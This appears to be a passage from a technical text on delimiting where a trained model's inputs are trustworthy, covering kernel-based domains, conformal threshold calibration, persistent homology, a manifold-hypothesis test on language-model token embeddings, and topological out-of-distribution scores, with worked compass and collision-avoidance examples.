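where k runs over the input's parameters and vᵢₖ is the squared width of the bell in direction k. As before, the combined score is α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)), and ζ is the threshold for accepting x. Unlike a union of balls, this test can accept an input that isn't very close to any single anchor. If 1,000 anchors contribute only 0.001 each, the combined score is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

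Because small contributions add up, fixed widths cause trouble as data accumulate. In a two-dimensional test with ζ = 0.5, the farthest accepted point was about 1.0 unit beyond the true boundary with few anchors and 3.4 units beyond it with many. The widths therefore have to shrink as the anchors become denser. Let g be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and gᵢₖ the difference in parameter k between anchor i and its nearest neighbour. With the default constants, the rule is

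vᵢₖ = (κ − λ) exp(−gᵢₖ/g) + λ, with κ = g² ln N and λ = e⁻¹⁰κ.

A bell's width is at most √(ln N) times the median gap, or about 3.7 gaps for 622,110 anchors. Isolated anchors get narrower bells, which limits how far a single stray record can extend the domain. The small constant λ keeps the widths above zero. With this rule and many anchors, the farthest accepted point in the same test was only 0.1 units beyond the boundary. Christensen and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed threshold, the volume where the domain and the true region disagree tends to zero. They assume at least two dimensions and anchors drawn uniformly from a bounded region without extremely sharp edges.

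Applying the rule to the twelve headings gives scores of about 0.986 for the centre, 0.996 for (1.2, 0) and 0.997 for the point at 15°. The scores rank the three inputs correctly, but a threshold of ζ = 0.5 accepts all of them. To exclude the centre, ζ has to be above 0.986.

Repeated records would distort both the gaps and the scores, so the program first merges records that the recording equipment can't reliably distinguish. After merging, the shape of the domain depends on which conditions occurred, not on how often each occurred. In one test, duplicates reduced the overlap with the duplicate-free domain to 0.685, and merging raised it to 0.936. Overlap is the volume two regions share divided by the total volume they cover, so it equals 1 when they are identical.

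The engineer may also know some points that must stay outside the domain. After setting the widths, the program corrects for them as follows:

1. It finds the known outside point with the highest score.
2. If that score is at most a chosen limit ξ, which must be below ζ, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it finds the anchor that contributes most to the score, multiplies that anchor's squared widths by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, and returns to step 1.

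The procedure always terminates, because repeatedly narrowing a bell drives its value at any point other than its anchor towards zero. In 72 synthetic tests, it brought every known outside point below the limit, but it also caused up to 5% of the previously passing inside test points to fail.

### Results on collision-avoidance data

Christensen and colleagues applied the method to recorded states from two simplified systems for avoiding mid-air collisions. The vertical system has four varying inputs: the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the aircraft's own climb rate, the time until the two are closest, and the previous advisory. The horizontal system has seven, including the distance and bearing to the other aircraft. The data provided 622,110 anchors for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one.

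For both systems, the true operating conditions were already known as a box of parameter ranges, so the researchers could measure precision (the share of accepted test points that were inside the box) and recall (the share of test points inside the box that the method accepted). Precision was above 0.99 at every threshold. Recall was at most 0.633 for the vertical system and 0.655 for the horizontal one, because the recorded states never reached large parts of the box. More records of the same kind probably wouldn't raise recall much, since just 5,000 anchors gave almost the same recall for the vertical system.

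The domain does better where the box is the wrong shape. In another experiment, the researchers excluded all states of the vertical system in which the two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They then measured the share of held-out points from this dangerous region that each method wrongly accepted:

| Method | False inclusion rate in the excluded region |
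|---|---|
| Convex hull | 0.547 |
| Kernel-based domain | 0.042 |
| Kernel-based domain, corrected with known outside points | 0.0055 |

The researchers ran the correction with 20,000 anchors and 62,192 known outside points, and the program narrowed 235 of the bells in 4,389 steps. The figure of 0.0055 is for a hazard that the engineers had already identified and sampled. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the correction provides no guarantee for a hazard the engineers have overlooked.

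Synthetic tests make it easier to separate the effect of the method from the effect of missing data. For a banana-shaped region, the overlap with the true region was 0.775 for the kernel-based domain and 0.338 for the hull. For a ring, the hull did slightly better, at 0.898 against 0.892, even though it included the entire hole. The hole was small compared with the ring, so including it reduced the overlap only slightly. The points the hull wrongly included were on average 0.358 units from the true boundary, compared with 0.144 for the kernel-based domain. Overlap is a misleading measure of quality if the hole contains the inputs that matter most, as it does for the compass.

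The researchers also tested how well different scores rank points inside a region above points outside it, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On four two-dimensional regions, the kernel-based domain scored between 0.970 and 0.992. A score based on the distances to an input's five nearest anchors was always within 0.002 of these results, and an ordinary kernel density estimate was slightly better on all four regions. The kernel-based domain's advantages over a distance test are therefore its graded score and its ability to use known outside points, rather than a better ranking. The one-class support vector machine scored 0.997 on two separate discs but only 0.337 on the banana-shaped region, though this may be due to the rule the researchers used to choose its settings.

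The weakest result came from a sparsely sampled region in five dimensions. With the default width rule and a threshold of 0.5, the overlap was at most 0.029, and increasing the number of anchors from 100 to 10,000 didn't help. With 1,000 anchors, the test accepted 86% of the points outside the region. In higher dimensions, more anchors lie within a given number of median gaps of an input, so their small contributions add up to a high score almost everywhere. Reducing the maximum width from about 2.6 median gaps to 1 raised the overlap to as much as 0.591. Christensen and colleagues suggest making the width depend on the dimension but leave a principled rule to future work. The scores still ranked the points reasonably well, at 0.856, so much of the problem was the threshold of 0.5.

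The method also depends on the choice of metric. Each bell is aligned with the parameter axes, which suits parameters that vary independently. With 1,000 anchors, the overlap was 0.916 for a narrow horizontal band but 0.744 for a steeply sloping one. In the horizontal collision system, bearings of −179° and 179° differ by only 2°, but under the metric they are almost the maximum distance apart.

Christensen and colleagues state that the domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes recorded dangerous conditions unless someone labels them, and it excludes safe conditions that nobody recorded. They did not test what happens when conditions change after deployment or when some labels are wrong. They regard the domain as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case and do not consider it sufficient for certification.

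### Setting the threshold with held-out scores

Split-conformal calibration replaces a guessed threshold, such as ζ = 0.5, with one taken from the scores of held-out inside samples. The engineer computes these scores after the domain and any corrections are final. With 99 scores and an allowed false exclusion rate of 10%, the threshold t is the 10th smallest score.

To prove that the false exclusion rate is at most 10%, suppose that the new input belongs to the domain and is exchangeable with the 99 held-out samples. Together they have 100 scores.

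1. If the test rejects the new input, its score is below t. At most 9 held-out scores are below t, so at most 9 of the other scores are less than or equal to the new one.
2. At most 10 of the 100 scores can have this property. If 11 did, the largest of those 11 would have at least 10 other scores less than or equal to it, which is a contradiction.
3. By exchangeability, the new score is as likely as any of the others to have the property. The probability that it does is therefore at most 10/100.

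The proof works for any fixed score and allows ties. For a budget ε and N held-out scores, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is ε(N + 1) rounded down. Since k must be at least 1, a budget of 10% needs at least 9 held-out scores and a budget of 1% needs at least 99.

The 10% is an average over both new inputs and possible sets of held-out samples. If the samples are independent and there are no ties, the actual false exclusion rate varies between sets of 99 samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 9,999 held-out samples, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

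Calibration can also set the radius for a union of balls. The score is minus the distance to the nearest training sample, so the 10th smallest score gives the 10th largest distance, which becomes the radius. For the twelve training samples and 99 headings drawn uniformly from the circle, the radius would typically be about 0.235. The test would accept (1.2, 0) and reject the point at 15°, which is among the 10% of points on the circle that it is allowed to reject.

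The proof doesn't involve outside inputs, so the result can't limit false inclusions. For any fixed score and threshold, if the test accepts at least one input, an outside distribution could put all its probability on that input. The false inclusion rate would then be 100%, while the 99 held-out scores and the limit on false exclusions would stay the same. Even a score that looks sensible can cause false inclusions. Suppose we score compass readings by minus their distance from the average of the training samples. Every genuine heading scores −1, so the threshold is −1 and the test makes no false exclusions, but it also accepts the centre, which isn't a heading, because the centre scores 0.

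With a good score, calibration can still give low false inclusion rates in practice. Christensen and colleagues tried false exclusion budgets of 1%, 5% and 10% on three synthetic regions, including the difficult five-dimensional one. The measured rates stayed close to the budgets, and the test rejected between 93.6% and 99.8% of the points outside the regions.

For the collision-avoidance systems, a 10% budget gave thresholds of 0.9923 and 0.9861, at which the domains rejected 41% and 54% of the test points inside the known operating conditions. These rates don't contradict the theorem, because the test points were not exchangeable with the records. Half were spread evenly over the parameter ranges, and the rest were random displacements of recorded states. An aircraft that flew through all parts of its permitted range equally often would trigger rejections far more than 10% of the time.

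## Recovering the shape of a domain with topology

Calibration gave the balls around the twelve headings a radius of about 0.235. At that radius the balls don't touch, so the domain is twelve separate pieces, although genuine headings form an unbroken circle. An engineer can use topology to count the pieces and holes of a domain, and the counts can help guide the choice of radius.

### Components, loops and voids

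Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching but not tearing or gluing. Homology is the branch of topology that counts holes. A component is a connected piece. A loop is a closed path that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the shape, like a path once around a ring. A void is an enclosed cavity, like the inside of a football. The Betti numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂ count the components, the independent loops and the voids, and higher Betti numbers count holes of higher dimension.

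A circle has one component and one loop, so b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 1. A filled disc has one component and no loops. The surface of a doughnut has one component, two loops (one around the hole and one around the tube) and one void. The twelve samples on their own have b₀ = 12 and no loops or voids, because they are isolated points. To find a loop in data, we first need a rule for joining the points, such as growing a ball around each one.

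### Counting holes by computer

A program can't count the holes in a union of balls by looking at a picture, least of all in 350 dimensions. Instead it builds a list called the Čech complex, or nerve, which contains:

- a vertex for every sample;
- an edge for every two samples whose balls overlap;
- a triangle for every three samples whose balls share a point;
- and so on for larger groups.

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, explain how to check whether the balls of radius r around a group of samples share a point. They do exactly when the smallest ball enclosing the samples has a radius of at most r, so a program can find that enclosing ball and check its radius.

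The nerve theorem guarantees that the list has the same Betti numbers as the union of balls. It applies to any collection of sets in which every set and every non-empty overlap can shrink to a point within itself. Balls meet this condition because they and their overlaps are convex.

On the circle at r = 0.3, neighbouring samples are 0.518 apart, so their balls overlap. Samples two places apart are 1 apart, so theirs don't. The complex has 12 vertices, 12 edges and no triangles. A matrix ∂₁ records which vertices each edge joins, and a matrix ∂₂ records which edges bound each triangle. The program computes

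b₀ = vertices − rank ∂₁ = 12 − 11 = 1,

b₁ = edges − rank ∂₁ − rank ∂₂ = 12 − 11 − 0 = 1.

At r = 0.6, the balls around samples two places apart also overlap. The complex now has 24 edges and 12 triangles. The triangles thicken the ring without filling its hole, so b₁ = 24 − 11 − 12 = 1.

The Rips complex is a substitute that takes less computation. It includes a triangle whenever all three pairs of balls overlap, even if the three balls share no point, so computing it requires only the distances between pairs of samples. But it can contain holes that the union of balls lacks. De Silva and Ghrist (2007), in *Coverage in sensor networks via persistent homology*, describe a family of examples that includes the twelve points. For r between 0.966 and 1, each ball overlaps every other ball except the one opposite. The union of balls is still a ring with one loop, while the Rips complex has the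 homology of a five-dimensional sphere, which has no loop.

### Letting the radius grow

Betti numbers at a single radius depend on the choice of radius. Persistent homology avoids the choice by growing the balls from radius zero and recording when each feature appears and vanishes. For the twelve headings, the record is short:

- At r = 0 there are twelve components.
- At r ≈ 0.259 all neighbouring balls meet. Eleven components merge into the twelfth, and a loop appears.
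- At r = 1 every ball reaches the centre, and the loop fills.

The loop therefore has a birth of 0.259, a death of 1 and a lifespan of 0.741. *Statistical Topology via Morse Theory Persistence and Nonparametric Estimation* (Bubenik, Carlson and colleagues, 2009) treats a long lifespan as evidence of a real feature and a short one as a likely artefact.

Missing data delays the birth of the loop. If we delete adjacent samples from the circle, the ring can't close until the balls on either side of the gap meet:

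| Adjacent samples deleted | Birth of the loop | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.259 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| 4 | 0.966 | 0.034 |
| 5 | no loop | – |

The connected components don't reveal the gap, because the remaining samples still join into one piece at 0.259. An engineer who knows that headings form a circle can take the loop's birth at 0.966 as a sign that records are missing across a wide sector. Without that knowledge, the same eight samples could equally well come from a vessel that never points into that sector, in which case the gap belongs outside the domain.

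### When the balls have the right shape

Niyogi and colleagues give conditions that guarantee that a union of balls has the same holes as the shape behind the data. Their theorem covers a smooth, closed shape M of any dimension, such as a curve or surface without edges. It relies on the reach of M, which is the largest distance R such that every point closer to M than R has a single nearest point on M. The reach of a circle is its radius, because its centre is equally near to every point on it. A shape has a small reach if it bends sharply or two of its parts nearly touch.

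The theorem has two conditions:

1. Every point of M lies within r/2 of a sample.
2. The radius r is less than √(3/5) R, or about 0.775 R.

The union of balls of radius r then shrinks continuously onto M, so the two have the same Betti numbers. *Persistent Stiefel-Whitney Classes of Tangent Bundles* (2025) extends this result to every radius between the smallest that satisfies the first condition and R/2.

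The proof moves each point of the union straight to its nearest point on M, which works as long as the path stays in the union. On the circle with r = 0.3, the accepted arrows that point due east have lengths from 0.7 to 1.3. They form one unbroken segment, so each can shrink or stretch to length 1 without leaving the union. A path could leave the union if the segment had a gap, with a far part covered by a ball from elsewhere on M. The limit on r relative to the reach prevents such gaps.

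Every point on the circle is at most 0.261 from the nearest of the twelve headings. The first condition therefore requires r to be at least 0.52, and the second requires it to be below 0.77. But any radius from 0.262 to just under 1 works, so the theorem guarantees less than half of the range that works.

Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy*, prove a sharper version that also allows for noise. Suppose that every point of the shape is within s of a sample, and every sample is within ν of the shape. A suitable radius exists if

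s + √2 ν ≤ (√2 − 1) R.

With ν = 0 and s = 0.261, their formula guarantees the right homology for every radius from about 0.31 to 0.95 on the circle. It also allows readings to be off by up to about 0.108, provided that every heading still has a reading within 0.261. The condition is the best possible for shapes in two or more dimensions, because when it fails, Attali and colleagues can construct a shape and a sample for which no radius gives the right homology. For manifolds (smooth shapes without edges), they prove a looser limit that allows s up to 0.586 R when there is no noise.

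Their result also covers shapes whose parts have different dimensions, but it requires a positive reach, and some natural domains have zero reach. Christensen and colleagues removed a block of dangerous states from the operating conditions of the vertical collision-avoidance system. There are points inside such a notch, arbitrarily close to an inner corner, that are equally close to two walls, so the remaining region has zero reach. Attali and colleagues cite extensions to some less regular shapes, but no one has shown that the bounds for these are tight.

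### How many samples the theorem needs

The two conditions don't mention probability. To say how many random samples satisfy them, however, Niyogi and colleagues assume that the samples are independent and spread *uniformly* over M. That is a strong assumption about the distribution. With failure probability δ and r < R/2, the required number is

n > β₁ (ln β₂ + ln(1/δ)),

where β₁ is roughly the volume of M divided by the volume of a ball of radius r/4, and β₂ is the same with r/8. Both balls have the dimension of M, not of the surrounding space. The formula comes from the same kind of covering argument as the recommended radius for a union of balls.

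For the circle with r = 0.5 and a 10% chance of failure, the bound gives 157 samples. A direct calculation shows that about 82 random samples are enough to meet the density condition. If we can place the samples evenly, 12 are enough at a slightly larger r.

The number of samples required grows quickly with dimension. *Learning Algebraic Varieties from Samples* (2018) calculates that a 90% guarantee for a four-dimensional shape with reach 1 and volume 1,000 takes more than 1.59 billion samples. That figure comes from a simplified version of the theorem, and the original formula with r close to R/2 gives about 16 million. Even that is a lot for four dimensions, and the lowest estimates for handwritten digits are around seven dimensions.

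### Stability and rates of convergence

The theorem gives a yes-or-no guarantee at one radius. The bottleneck distance measures how far the births and deaths computed from samples are from the true ones. It compares two persistence diagrams, each of which plots features as points, with birth on one axis and death on the other. Each feature is paired either with a feature in the other diagram or with a point whose birth equals its death, which represents a feature that vanishes as soon as it appears. The distance is the largest shift in any birth or death, under the pairing that makes this shift smallest.

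In Bubenik and colleagues' example, one diagram contains (0, 2) and (1.1, 1.4), and the other contains only (0, 2.2). The point (0, 2) is paired with (0, 2.2), 0.2 away. The short-lived feature, (1.1, 1.4), is paired with the diagonal point (1.25, 1.25), 0.15 away. The distance between the diagrams is the larger of these, 0.2.

Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved the stability theorem, which limits this distance. For growing balls, the diagrams of two sets differ by no more than the Hausdorff distance between the sets. If every sensor reading shifts by at most 0.01, no birth or death moves by more than 0.01. The loop of the complete circle is born at radius 0 and dies at radius 1. The twelve samples are within a Hausdorff distance of 0.261 of the circle, and their loop is born at radius 0.259, which is almost the largest shift the theorem allows.

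Stability turns a bound on the error in estimating a support into a bound on the error in estimating its persistence diagram. If every ball of radius r centred on the support has a probability of at least arᵇ, the union of balls around n samples approaches the support at a rate of (log n/n)^(1/b). *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* proves that the expected bottleneck distance between the estimated and true diagrams is then at most a constant times this rate. No other estimator can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, halving the error takes twice as many samples when b = 1 and about a thousand times as many when b = 10. The true diagram depends only on the support, so it doesn't change with how often inputs fall in each region.

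The constant depends on a and b, which an engineer does not know. Fasy et al. (2013) point out that this makes it hard to turn such rates into confidence intervals. An engineer can therefore know that the diagram will converge, but not how accurate it is with the samples at hand.

### Checking that data cover a specified region

Once the operating conditions are specified, an engineer may want to know whether the training samples cover them. De Silva and Ghrist studied the same problem for sensors scattered over a region at unknown positions. Each sensor covers a disc of radius r_c and detects only which other sensors are within range. They wanted to certify from this information alone that the discs leave no gap.

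*Failure Filtrations for Fenced Sensor Networks* (2011) restates the two-dimensional version. The region is a polygon with a sensor at every corner, and the sensors along its boundary form a fence, each within r_b of the next. The program builds the Rips complex, which has a triangle for every three sensors that are all within r_b of one another, and looks for a set of triangles that fills the fence, meaning that all the edges cancel except those on the fence. If such a set exists and r_c is at least r_b/√3, the discs of radius r_c around the sensors cover the whole region.

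To see why, take any triangle whose sides are at most r_b. Every point in it is within r_b/√3 of a corner, so the sensors cover the whole triangle. Now suppose the region had an uncovered point p. Then no triangle would contain p. But the fence winds around p, so any set of triangles with the fence as its boundary must include one that contains p, which is a contradiction.

To apply this to a model, we replace the sensors with training samples and the region with the operational design domain. For r_c we take the distance over which the claim about the model holds, such as the 0.2 units in the earlier example with errors in degrees. A successful check then proves that every point of the specified region lies within r_c of a training sample. This requires three things:

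- The region and the samples need common coordinates, with a metric in which the same radius is appropriate everywhere.
- There must be samples all along the boundary. For a square with sides of length 1 and r_c = 0.1, the fence needs 24 of them. In ten dimensions the boundary of a cube has 20 faces, each of which is nine-dimensional.
- The interior needs enough samples to cover it. Homology can verify coverage but doesn't reduce the number of samples it takes.

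De Silva and Ghrist's general theorem works in any dimension and needs no predefined fence, only sensors that can detect when the boundary is near. But it compares Rips complexes at two ranges, the larger at least √10 times the smaller, and certifies coverage everywhere except in a strip along the boundary. It also assumes that the region isn't too pinched or wrinkled. *When and Why the Topological Coverage Criterion Works* (Cavanna, Gardner and Sheehy, 2017) removes the assumption of a smooth boundary and lets different sensors have different radii. Varying the radii would suit a model whose errors grow faster in some conditions than in others. *Coverage Criterion in Sensor Networks Stable under Perturbation* (Hiraoka and Kusano, 2014) proves a version that tolerates small movements of the sensors.

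If the check fails, the discs may still cover the region. De Silva and Ghrist call the problem trivial when the positions are known, as they usually are for training samples. With two or three parameters, a program can find any uncovered points directly. The homological method is more useful when an engineer has only rough comparisons between records, such as "these two are within measurement error of each other". Its filling triangles also serve as a certificate that an assessor can check without trusting the program that found them.

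### What topology adds

Persistent homology narrows the choice of radius without held-out samples. The calibrated radius of 0.235 is just below the radius at which the loop appears, so a small increase would join the domain into one ring. But the loop lasts until r = 1, and its lifespan is no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.9. At r = 0.9 the domain accepts arrows as short as 0.1, which are implausible readings from a working compass. At r = 0.26 the domain also has the right Betti numbers, but it still rejects the point at 15°.

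Divol (2020), in *Minimax Adaptive Estimation in Manifold Inference*, picks a scale from the samples by a different geometric rule. For each scale t, he fills in the convex hull of every group of samples that fits in a ball of radius t, then measures how far the filled set extends from the samples. This distance grows about as fast as t until t reaches the largest gap in the sampling, and then levels off. The candidates for t are the radii of the smallest balls that enclose groups of samples, and Divol chooses the smallest positive candidate at which the distance is at most a fraction λ of t. For the twelve headings and λ = 0.6, this gives t = 0.5. The rule is proven accurate for samples from smooth shapes under limits on density and reach, but it isn't guaranteed to give the right Betti numbers, and someone still has to choose λ.

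Topology also detects the holes that a convex hull fills. A hull never has a loop or a void, so a long-lived loop in the data suggests that the hull includes an empty region. The death of the loop locates the emptiest point, which for the compass is the centre. An engineer can then ask a domain expert whether that input is impossible, dangerous or merely unrecorded, since all three produce the same persistence diagram.

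The Betti numbers of a support also stay the same under any continuous invertible change of coordinates, so they satisfy Le Lan and Dinh's principle, which density and distance both fail. However, the Betti numbers estimated from samples can change. Suppose we record the north component of each heading in a unit ten times as large, which divides every north value by ten. The circle becomes a narrow ellipse that still has one loop, but the balls around the twelve samples now join across the ellipse before they join along it. The large loop disappears from the diagram, leaving only a few small loops with lifespans of at most 0.02. The ellipse has a reach of 0.01, so the theorem would require far denser sampling.

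### What topology leaves open

Betti numbers describe the domain as a whole and can't determine whether a particular input belongs to it. A ring around the origin has the same Betti numbers as a ring around (100, 100), though the two share no points. To decide whether (1.2, 0) is in the domain, the program still has to measure a distance and compare it with a radius, as with an ordinary union of balls.

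The guarantee also depends on the reach, which a finite sample doesn't determine. A smooth curve can pass through all twelve samples and follow the circle except for a tiny, sharp wiggle between two of them. The wiggle can make the reach as small as we like without changing the samples. Methods for estimating the reach exist, but Divol notes that they have their own parameters to tune. Bubenik and colleagues object that the approach of Niyogi and colleagues requires knowing the size of the smallest features in advance. Like the separation distance, the reach is a geometric assumption that replaces one about the distribution, and someone has to justify it from knowledge of the equipment or the task.

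Stability gives little protection against outliers, because a single distant record can make the Hausdorff distance large. Suppose the compass fails once during recording and adds (0, 0) to the training data. At r = 0.5 the ball around this record touches the other twelve balls and divides the hole into twelve smaller ones, which all fill by r = 0.518. One bad record out of thirteen reduces the lifespan of the main loop from 0.741 to 0.259. Blumberg, Gal and colleagues (2012) warn that a small proportion of bad samples can change persistent homology arbitrarily. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) shows how to clean the samples before placing balls around them, under several models of noise. But cleaning reintroduces assumptions about how the noise arises and may delete rare but legitimate records.

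The Čech complex can also become too large to compute. When r reaches 1, all twelve balls share the centre, and the complex contains all 4,095 possible groups of samples. With 100 samples, it would contain about 10³⁰. Programs limit the number of groups by stopping at small radii and low-dimensional holes, or by using an alpha complex, which leaves out redundant groups and, in d dimensions, contains none of more than d + 1 samples. For the 622,110 anchors of the vertical collision-avoidance system, a list of the pairs alone would have about 190 billion entries.

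### Testing whether data lie on a manifold

The theorem of Niyogi and colleagues assumes that the data lie on or near a manifold. Unless the manifold is restricted further, every finite dataset satisfies this assumption, because some smooth curve passes through any finite set of points. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2016) therefore ask whether a manifold of a given dimension, with limited volume and a minimum reach, fits the data to a given accuracy. Their algorithm reports either that such a manifold exists under somewhat looser limits or that none exists under somewhat tighter ones. With enough independent samples, its answer is correct with high probability. The two sets of limits differ by a constant factor, and both answers are true when a manifold fits under the looser limits but not under the tighter ones.

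Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) object in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* that the earlier paper doesn't give the values of key constants, so nobody can run its test in practice. They designed a practical test and applied it to language models. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens and uses 768 numbers for each.

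The test counts how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a chosen token. As in Pope and colleagues' estimates of intrinsic dimension, the count should grow like rᵐ on an m-dimensional manifold, so its logarithm plotted against log r should be a straight line with slope m. A significant change of slope at a distance below the reach is evidence against a manifold. Robinson and colleagues also test a looser model, a fibre bundle, in which the slope can fall but not rise as r grows. The table gives the number of tokens at which they rejected the manifold hypothesis at the 0.001 significance level.

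| Model | Tokens | Rejections | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test, but a single genuine failure would refute the hypothesis for the whole set. The counts need some caution, because testing 50,000 tokens at the 0.001 level without a correction would produce about 50 rejections by chance, and testing 32,000 would produce about 32. Robinson and colleagues report p-values that account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the smallest would be hard to attribute to chance, since multiplying each by the number of tokens gives about 0.01 or less. At least some of the failures are therefore probably genuine. The estimated dimension also varies greatly within each model. At small radii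 in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have an estimate of 20 or below and another quarter have 531 or above, which is hard to reconcile with a manifold that has the same dimension everywhere.

The test's weak point is its dependence on the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting the graphs for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, a change of slope may only mean that the manifold bends sharply. They accept this, and conclude that the embeddings either don't form a manifold or form one with high curvature. Both possibilities are a problem for the theorem of Niyogi and colleagues, because it assumes a manifold and requires very dense sampling if that manifold is sharply curved, while a vocabulary has a fixed number of tokens.

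A token vocabulary is unusual because a program can check membership by looking the token up in a list. The result matters more for domains that engineers build in an embedding space they assume is smooth. A topological guarantee is still possible for a shape that isn't a manifold, because Attali and colleagues' theorem covers shapes of mixed dimension. But some of the irregularities that Robinson and colleagues describe look like pinch points, where the shape narrows to a point and widens again. The reach is zero at such a point, and neither theorem guarantees a radius at which the balls have the right holes.

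## Topological scores for single inputs

The Betti numbers of a domain can't determine whether a particular input belongs to it. Some researchers therefore apply topology to the pattern of activity that an input produces inside the trained network. *Topological Uncertainty* (Lacombe, Ike et al., 2021) turns this pattern into a score, which is low when the input activates the network much as the training data did. The method needs no density estimate or generative model, and it works on an already trained network. It instead assumes that inputs from outside the domain activate the network differently.

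### From activations to a score

A layer of a network connects input units to output units, and each connection has a weight. For a given input, the calculation has five steps:

1. For each connection from unit i to unit j, multiply the weight W(i, j) by xᵢ, the activity of unit i. The absolute value of the result is the strength of that connection for this input.
2. Start with unconnected units and add the connections from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would close a loop. The result is a maximum spanning tree, which links all the units with the largest possible total strength.
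3. List the strengths in the tree in decreasing order.
4. Compare this list with the average list for the training inputs that received the same label from the network. The distance between two lists of N strengths is √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)²].
5. Repeat for every layer and average the distances. This average is the Topological Uncertainty of the input.

The list in step 3 is a persistence diagram in which connection strength replaces the radius of the balls. Every unit starts as a separate component, and each entry records the strength at which two components merge.

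A layer with 784 input units and 512 output units has 401,408 connections, and the tree keeps 1,295 of them. *Topological Uncertainty* reports that loading a layer of this size as a graph takes up to 0.9 seconds on a laptop processor, and finding a tree takes about 0.03 seconds. *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (Datta, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) points out that treating a network as a sequence of separate layers leaves out skip connections, which carry signals past one or more layers and are common in modern networks.

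### A compass network with one layer

Suppose a network sorts compass readings into two categories, A and B, with a single layer. From a reading with east component e and north component n, it computes 2e + n for A and −e + 3n for B, and it chooses the larger. The heading (0.6, 0.8), about 53° north of east, gives four connection strengths:

- north to B: 3 × 0.8 = 2.4
- east to A: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2
- north to A: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
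- east to B: 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

The first three connections link all four units, and the fourth would close a loop. The list is therefore (2.4, 1.2, 0.8).

The network assigns six of the twelve training headings to A, and their average list is (2.28, 1.17, 0.58). The six headings in B have the same average, because step 1 discards signs and so gives opposite headings the same list. The score of (0.6, 0.8) is

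√[((2.4 − 2.28)² + (1.2 − 1.17)² + (0.8 − 0.58)²) / 3] ≈ 0.15.

The training headings themselves score between 0.27 and 0.54. The three test inputs give these results:

| Input | List of strengths | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1.51 |
| Point on the circle at 15° | 1.93, 0.97, 0.78 | 0.26 |
| (1.2, 0) | 2.4, 1.2, 0 | 0.34 |

A threshold of 0.55 accepts every genuine heading and rejects the centre. It also accepts the faulty reading (1.2, 0), as the balls did. That reading gets a lower score than the training sample (1, 0), which scores 0.38.

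### Detection results

Lacombe and colleagues first tested the score on networks that classify molecules, using two small collections, MUTAG and COX2. The foreign data for each network were the other collection and 100 random graphs with about as many vertices and edges as the real molecules. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar molecules, the score rejected all the foreign graphs in all four tests, while a test based on softmax confidence accepted more than 90% of them.

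The results were weaker for a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column of the table gives the share of foreign images that Topological Uncertainty (TU) accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

| Foreign images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, TU | Foreign images accepted by TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.549 | 0.864 | 65.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.583 | 0.947 | 25.4% |
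| House numbers | 0.276 | 0.658 | 83.6% |
| Textures | 0.326 | 0.573 | 90.3% |
| Uniform noise | 0.318 | 0.802 | 59.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.272 | 0.882 | 18.8% |

TU did better than confidence on every collection, but confidence was a weak competitor. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on house numbers and textures, which means that the foreign images usually received higher confidence than the familiar ones. Rejecting the *most* confident predictions instead would have given 0.724 and 0.674 respectively, both better than TU, though an engineer would not have known in advance to reverse the test. TU is still not a strong guard, since it accepts 59% of images made of random static.

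TU can also rise as a network's accuracy falls. When Lacombe and colleagues flipped more and more pixels in handwritten digits, accuracy dropped and TU increased, while confidence stayed close to 1. With blurred digits, confidence also fell as accuracy dropped. They note that a link between TU and accuracy is not guaranteed without further assumptions about the distribution of inputs and labels.

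### The domain that a threshold defines

The score and a threshold t define the domain D = {x : TU(x) ≤ t}. Membership in D can be computed, and D is specific to one network. Lacombe and colleagues take t from the scores of the training inputs. The network and the average lists both depend on those inputs, so limiting false exclusions would require calibrating t on the scores of held-out inputs instead.

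One advantage of this domain over a threshold on confidence is that it is bounded at any threshold, provided the score includes a fully connected first layer in which every input coordinate has at least one non-zero weight. The strongest connection in a layer is always in the tree, and in this first layer its strength grows without limit as the input moves away from the origin, so the score does too. By contrast, Hein and colleagues proved that the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 100% in almost every direction away from the origin.

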